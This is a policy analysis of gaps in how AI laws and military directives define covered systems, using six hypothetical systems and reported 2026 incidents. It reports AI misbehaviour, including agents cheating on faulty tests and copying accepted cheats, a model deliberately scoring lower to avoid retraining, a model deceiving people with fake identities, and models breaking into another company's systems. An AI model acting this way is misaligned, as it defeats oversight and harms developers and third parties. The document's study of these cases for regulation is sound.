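| International AI Safety Report | No, because people could regain control | None |

The Hawley–Blumenthal wording gives the earliest warning, but it would also cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. That breadth is tolerable in a list of things to test for but would be unworkable in a duty to report every incident. By contrast, by the time the international report's condition is met, a regulator's fine or order to withdraw the model might achieve nothing. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two because it tests whether people can still reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

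SB 53 also has a more promising provision that doesn't require an injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The provision covers only deception of the developer. ChinaTechNews mentions another case, made public in August 2026, in which an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The provision would not apply if a model did that to outsiders while hiding nothing from its developer.

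## Six systems tested against every definition

No AI system falls under every official definition, and some that could do serious harm fall under almost none. The six systems below are hypothetical, but most resemble ones that companies or armed forces already use.

1. An American company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It sells the model worldwide as a coding agent, which edits files and runs programs for hours without instructions.
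2. The same company trains a stronger model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and never releases it. Its engineers, some of whom work in Dublin, use the model to write product code and to help train the next model.
3. The US Army uses software that marks possible targets on a map and ranks them. An officer has a few seconds to approve or reject each one, and the software cannot fire.
4. A US military agent breaks into enemy networks and chooses which machines to disable. Nobody approves its individual steps.
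5. A company trains a model on protein sequences with 10²⁴ FLOP and sells access to laboratories. A user describes a property, such as binding to a certain receptor, and the model proposes a protein that should have it.
6. Thousands of ordinary coding agents from different firms work on shared software projects and read one another's accepted code. When one agent cheats to pass a faulty test, others copy it.

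In the table, "disputed" marks the points on which lawyers disagree, and "unclear" marks wording that nobody has settled.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | AI Act: high-risk system | AI Act: general-purpose model | AI Act: systemic risk | SB 53 | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding agent | No | Only for a listed use | Yes | Presumed | No | No standing rule; disputed whether a letter can restrict online use |
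| 2. Internal model | No | Only for a listed use | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No standing rule; a letter could restrict foreign staff |
| 3. Targeting software | Unclear; no senior review in any case | No | Only a model inside it that is also sold in the EU | Same | Only a model inside it | Probably |
| 4. Cyber agent | No | No | Only a model inside it that is also sold in the EU | Same | Only a model inside it | Probably |
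| 5. Protein model | No | Rarely | No | No | No | Not the model, but possibly some designs |
| 6. Copying agents | No | Each agent separately | Each model separately | Each model separately | Each model separately | No standing rule |

The coding agent is the simplest case. Its model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is five times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk but half the threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 also counts later training, so slightly more than another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the model under the law.

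### A model that never leaves the company

The AI Act uses two phrases for the moment when its rules begin to apply. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including the provider's "own use in the Union". Article 2 applies the second phrase to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether the rules apply when a company uses its own model and never sells it.

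Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and gives two arguments that the Act applies. The first is that "placing on the market" includes use in the provider's own business. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support, because the last example Freshfields lists from them is a model used for internal processes. But "placing on the market" would then mean nearly the same as "putting into service", and few people would describe giving software to their own staff as putting it on the market.

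Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive. Engineers can do little with a bare model, so the company builds it into a system with an interface, tools and permissions. When the Dublin staff start using that system, the company puts it into service. Under Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, a provider's model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the duties for models would apply.

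However, the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it may well decide the case. A model that only summarised staff meetings would be exempt. System 2 is harder to call inessential, because it writes the code for the company's products. The company could reply that developing a product is different from providing it, and that its engineers could have written the code themselves, though more slowly.

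The company might also claim one of the Act's two research exceptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo reads this exception as ending when staff begin to use the system, even if the public never does. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The preamble contrasts this with "product-oriented" research but defines neither term.

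To distinguish scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which counts work with a substance as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne a year. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo accepts that scale is a doubtful test, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but does pure science. System 2 does not qualify for the exception, whatever its scale, because its purpose is to improve products.

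The Act probably covers system 2 while the Dublin engineers use it, but the company could withdraw their access. The Act also applies to foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but that clause does not mention models. A company could therefore probably avoid the duties for general-purpose models by keeping its strongest model in California.

A model that the company later releases is less of a problem, because the duties for models with systemic risk cover the whole lifecycle, including development. But Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission's guidelines hardly explain the duties during development, although the Commission had promised to clarify them.

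California's law avoids most of this argument. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will exceed the threshold, whether or not it ever releases the model. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally"
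- protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the company does not have to publish a report on a model until outsiders get access to it.

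Such a model was involved in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

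Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but only models that the Act covers. SB 53 might not have required a report either. Even if the model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the break-in would have required a report only if it injured someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale or involved certain kinds of deception against OpenAI.

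Companies may soon keep more of their models internal. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November). People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

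The sources are anonymous, and an earlier estimate suggested a smaller gap. Pistillo notes that in spring 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. But if companies do hold back the models they consider most dangerous, duties that depend on release will not apply to those models.

### Two military systems

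The AI Act excludes both the targeting software and the cyber agent because their purpose is military. Even if the targeting software is a weapon system under the Pentagon's directive, the officer's approval exempts it from senior review.

The directive clearly excludes the cyber agent. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) left out "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 text leaves out cyberspace "capabilities". The directive does cover other force that has no physical impact, so a drone that chose which enemy radios to jam would have to meet its rules on testing and human judgment, but an agent that switched off the same radios through a network would not.

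A plausible reason is that a cyber tool can become useless as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits, so a two-stage review designed for weapons that take years to build would suit it badly. Cyber operations also have their own rules. US law requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation and to report on its legal reviews of cyber weapons. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, requires the agent to be "controllable". But no public rule requires senior officials to examine a cyber agent's autonomy before anyone develops it.

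SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight", which fits the agent well. But the law excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer whose frontier model powered the agent would therefore have to plan for criminals using the model this way, but not for lawful use by the Pentagon.

Export law probably covers both military systems. The State Department licenses exports of military software, and the Commerce Department's control list includes software that delivers or controls tools for breaking into computers. These rules determine which foreign buyers can have the software but do not govern how American forces use it.

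### A protein model that is too specialised to count

Training the protein model took ten times the compute threshold in the European Commission's working test for a general-purpose model, but the test also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission excludes narrow models whatever they generate, so it would not help much to argue that the protein model generates text because biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Pistillo likewise gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a model that is not general-purpose.

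SB 53 does not cover the protein model (system 5), which used a hundredth of the required compute. Lowering the threshold would not change this, because the law covers only models built for general use. The legislators listed biological attacks among their concerns, but they defined the covered models by breadth, and a design tool is dangerous because of its skill in one subject. The law therefore covers a large chatbot that explains how to produce a known toxin but not a specialized model that designs a new one. The biological threshold in President Biden's revoked order would have covered the protein model.

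Suppose someone with no training in biology asks a frontier chatbot to operate the protein model, choose the best design and order the materials. SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". The chatbot probably contributed materially here, since the user could not have managed without it. The chatbot's developer would then have to consider this risk, but the protein model's developer would not.

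Other rules apply to what people do with a design. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing such weapons, and US criminal law does the same for individuals. American laboratories must register before they handle listed pathogens and toxins. Export controls cover many of the same organisms and some of the information needed to produce them, so sending a design for a listed toxin abroad could require a licence.

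The most practical time to check is when someone orders DNA, because a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes a protein to make the protein. Many DNA suppliers voluntarily compare orders with known dangerous sequences. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and President Trump ordered its revision in May 2025.

Protein design models can weaken nucleic acid screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants of dangerous proteins, with different sequences but similar predicted structures. Screening software missed many of them, and after an update it still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how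 many would have been toxic.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The evidence for system 6 comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or break its instructions by writing code to satisfy the test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show which code had passed the tests.

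| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

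Vaid traced the high first-round rate to a line telling teams that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Lone agents given that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such line.

Catching a cheat afterwards helped only partly. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly before the record showed a cheat as accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

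The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results don't show that system 6 exists. The networks ran copies of a single OpenAI model, the researcher planted the first cheater in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mix of models might therefore slow the spread of cheating, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

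The experiments show why a definition of a single model or system can miss the problem. An evaluator who tested the most-used model alone would record a cheating rate of 7%, but the same model with the same weights cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. A developer could do this with its own agents, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifically requires it to test them alongside a rival's agents.

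Suppose the agents in system 6 all contribute to a widely used security program. One is assigned to fix a flaw and writes code that passes a faulty test but leaves the flaw in place. The project accepts the code, and agents from five other firms copy the method. Months later, criminals use the unrepaired flaws to steal from thousands of companies. Writing software is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. SB 53 refers to a "single incident involving a frontier model", and it is unclear whether thefts linked by a copied method are one incident or thousands. Each developer reports only on its own models, so none would have to describe the whole chain.

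The automated test, which labelled bad code as accepted, did the most to spread the cheating, but it may not count as AI. In the EU, a test that only carries out rules written by people is not an "AI system".

### Which gaps are deliberate

Some of these gaps are explicit exclusions. Others arise because drafters chose a word without such a case in mind, or because several sets of rules each leave it to another.

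| Gap | Most likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agent, under the directive | Deliberate | Explicit exclusion in 2012, repeated in 2023 |
| Both military systems, under the AI Act | Deliberate | Explicit exclusion for military purposes |
| Coding agent, under SB 53 | Deliberate | Legislators wanted to spare developers behind the frontier |
| Internal model, under the AI Act | Accident of wording | "Putting into service" applies to systems but not to models |
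| Targeting software, under the directive | Accident of wording | "Weapon system" comes from a general military dictionary |
| Protein model, under AI laws | Left to other rules | Biosecurity rules cover organisms, laboratories and some DNA orders |
| Copying agents, under every text | Left to other rules | Each duty concerns one model, one system or one use |

Several cases mix deliberate choice with oversight. California's drafters chose their threshold deliberately, but they probably did not expect it to miss frontier models, as it now does. The EU also deliberately exempted purely internal processes, even if the missing phrase was an accident. California's omission of protein models looks more like a choice than an oversight, because the drafters could have copied the biological threshold from Biden's order.

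Gaps that lawmakers left for other rules to cover are the hardest to identify, because no text records that assumption. For the copying agents, lawmakers could reasonably expect the model's developer to test it, the firm that builds an agent to limit what it can do, and the project that accepts the agent's code to check it. Each could do its part and still miss a cheat that spreads between firms, because no rule requires any of them to examine the agents together.

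## How the definitions get changed

How quickly lawmakers can close a gap depends on where they put the definition. California wrote its compute threshold into a statute, while the EU lets the Commission adjust the one in the AI Act. The Pentagon can reissue its directive on its own authority, and the Commerce Department can restrict a single model by writing to its developer.

| Change | Who decides | How fast | Notice | Appeal | Used by December 2026? |
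|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold in SB 53 | Legislature and governor | About a year | Public report and bill | Lawsuit against the statute | No |
| New threshold in the AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Several months | Public | EU courts | No |
| Designation of one model under the AI Act | Commission | No fixed period | To the provider | Reassessment after six months; EU courts | No known case |
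| New text of Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense | As fast as it likes | To Congress, within 30 days afterwards | None | In 2023; no public 2026 text |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | At once | To one company | Very limited | Yes |

### California's threshold

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes this review. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026.

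If the legislature accepted the first report and the governor signed a bill in the autumn, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. If the yearly gain were sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold that was right on the day of the report would be six times too high by then. Legislators could avoid the delay with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

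When SB 53 passed, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warned of "scope creep" as cheaper computing pushed more developers over the threshold, and presented the yearly review as the remedy. The department now also has to consider the opposite problem of frontier models that stay below the threshold.

SB 53's instructions favour keeping a compute number. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would be harder to predict and to apply than a compute threshold, and probably harder to verify. The department must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation that suits the law's purposes. But the federal government chooses its "covered frontier models" through a classified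 process run by the National Security Agency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, so California has no public federal definition to copy.

### The Commission's two powers

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a rule that EU legislators authorise the Commission to adopt to adjust parts of a law. The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting the act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

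This is faster than amending a statute, but the Commission still has to decide when a change is "necessary". If the Commission wanted only the ten or twenty most advanced models in the upper tier, it might raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kaplan's finding that frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought is a reason not to raise it very far.

Designation under Article 52 lets the European Commission classify a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the rule for other models. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment and also sue in the EU courts, but suing does not automatically suspend its duties. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold also has little to gain by waiting, because even if it convinces the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, its duties continue until the Commission notifies it.

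### Changes without a public procedure

NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year, as often as California reviews its definitions. But the Pentagon does not have to publish a draft, take comments or explain its choices. People outside the Pentagon cannot appeal, because the directive gives them no rights.

An is-informed letter is faster still. Rozenshtein explains that it imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under the Act from most ordinary judicial review, so a company challenging a letter in court can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers. The letter to Anthropic lasted 18 days, which was too short for a court to test either argument.

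### Rules against discretion

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that everyone can plan for it. A start-up can work out whether SB 53 will apply before it rents any chips, and an official cannot change the answer out of dislike for its chief executive. But companies can also use a known threshold to evade a rule, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's connections to get under the 2022 chip rule. An official with discretion could have restricted the A800 as soon as it appeared.

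The government made this kind of argument for acting case by case in June. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented the letter to Anthropic as a reluctant last resort. No published rule covered the jailbreak he described, and writing one would have taken months, while the department acted three days after Fable 5's release.

Critics reply that a government can act quickly while still being open and following a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is hard to reconcile with a risk-based policy, unless officials had unpublished evidence about Fable 5.

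*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that, while the administration's framework remains unpublished, it is unclear who may see it or whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that the system had emerged from several steps, none of which was enough by itself. Three of these steps came after the president's June order on a voluntary framework and the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August,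 the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although two people familiar with the matter said it was choosing who could use the newest models. The official may be legally right, since OpenAI was free to refuse. But OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models, and its chief executive called the limited launch "bad news". Conner's description fits this episode well, but the episode doesn't show how the administration treats other developers, and the framework's secrecy makes that hard to find out.

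Calling the scheme "voluntary" may also protect it from the courts. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. A company that agrees to a request, however, has no order to challenge.

Conner mainly worries about favouritism. In his example, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", and deny it to the Democrats. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant that power along with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had similarly called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political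 favouritism.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a comparable problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law requiring a licence to show a film. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that any ban before a court's decision must be brief. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but would include such protections in any system for licensing them.

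That approach would suit emergency orders on AI models. Officials could act the day they learned of a danger, but the order would lapse after, say, 30 days unless they persuaded a court to extend it. Standing duties, such as publishing a safety framework, are less urgent and can wait for a published rule. California may soon have to design its own emergency power, because recommendations the Governor released in November would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order a developer to shut down a model immediately.

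### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, policy writer Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, identified by a feature such as their yearly spending on AI research and development. Financial supervisors already work in the same way, examining a bank's controls as a whole without waiting for it to make a particularly large loan.

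They argue that a company's spending is easier to track than the compute behind each of its models, especially now that developers improve models through reinforcement learning and extra computation during use. They also argue that some dangers, such as poor security, an employee stealing weights, or careless internal use of an unreleased model, are problems of the whole organisation, and that a company can have them before any one of its models crosses a threshold.

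SB 53 places no requirements on a developer that never exceeds 10²⁶ operations in one model, even if that developer leads the world. A company-based trigger, such as $1 billion a year in AI research spending, would almost certainly cover a world-leading developer of this kind. The developer could not avoid the trigger by training several medium-sized models instead of one large one. It might try to move research into separate companies, but the trigger could count affiliates together, as SB 53's revenue test already does.

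A spending threshold can miss a dangerous model built by a small firm. EvolutionaryScale had raised $142 million when it announced its protein model ESM3, which was well above the biological threshold in President Biden's order. Even if the firm had spent all of that money in one year, it would have been far below a $1 billion threshold. The problem gets worse every year as training costs fall.

Supporters of a company-based trigger can answer that the largest companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, so regulating them gives everyone else some warning. This is a fair answer for general-purpose models but a weaker one for specialised models, which large companies may have no commercial reason to build. It also leaves open who should act on the warning once small firms catch up. A company-based trigger therefore looks like a good replacement for SB 53's compute test for large developers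 but a poor one for Biden's biological threshold.

### Regulating measured capability

The other candidate is to base duties on what a model can do. Many developers already set such thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that they specify in advance a capability that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use a biological weapon. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without:

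uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 25 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. If a law's trigger were 10 points, the developer and the regulator could each claim the trial supported them. Narrowing the interval to about 12 to 18 points would take 1,000 people in each group.

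A broader measure would avoid the need for a separate trial for every danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan answered in December with Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Because loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, he compares it in his post with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which measures finished models.

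Both men were writing about limits that laboratories would set for themselves to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. A legislature could similarly require stronger safeguards at each step of a capability scale. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A law that applied to models scoring 170 or more would also give whoever chose the benchmarks some control over which models it covered. And a general score is a poor guide to any one danger, since a model could gain points in mathematics without becoming better at planning an attack.

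Timing is a harder problem, because a developer can only test a model that exists. If the law required tests before release, engineers might use the model internally for months, or thieves might copy it, before the developer had to test it. Testing partly trained versions would help, although the later stages of training can make a model much more capable. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after every substantial update.

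Even when the tests come in time, their results may be inconclusive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reported that the best models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the harder tests that developers had used to show that a model was below a danger threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A law would therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If duties applied unless a developer proved that its model was below the threshold, they might cover nearly every advanced model, but if the regulator had to prove that a model was above it, some dangerous models would go unregulated.

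Models can also behave differently when tested. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document warning that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. A legal trigger would create much the same situation, because a high score would bring restrictions. Testers can train a model on the task to reveal hidden ability, but that takes time and close access to the model. A developer that wanted a low score could also test its model badly.

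These objections are weaker if the law does not rely on the capability test alone. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends, much as Heim and Koessler did, using a number such as compute only as a first screen before testing the model itself. It also recommends checks for significant changes after training and a power to update the criteria. Under such a law, compute or company spending would determine early on which developers must test their models, and the results would determine which of them have heavier duties. A separate, lower threshold for biological models would also cover specialised developers.

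Outside assessors would still need access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Even with that evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about what it meant. A regulator that based legal duties on such an assessment would need the power to read the redacted parts, as would a court hearing the company's appeal.
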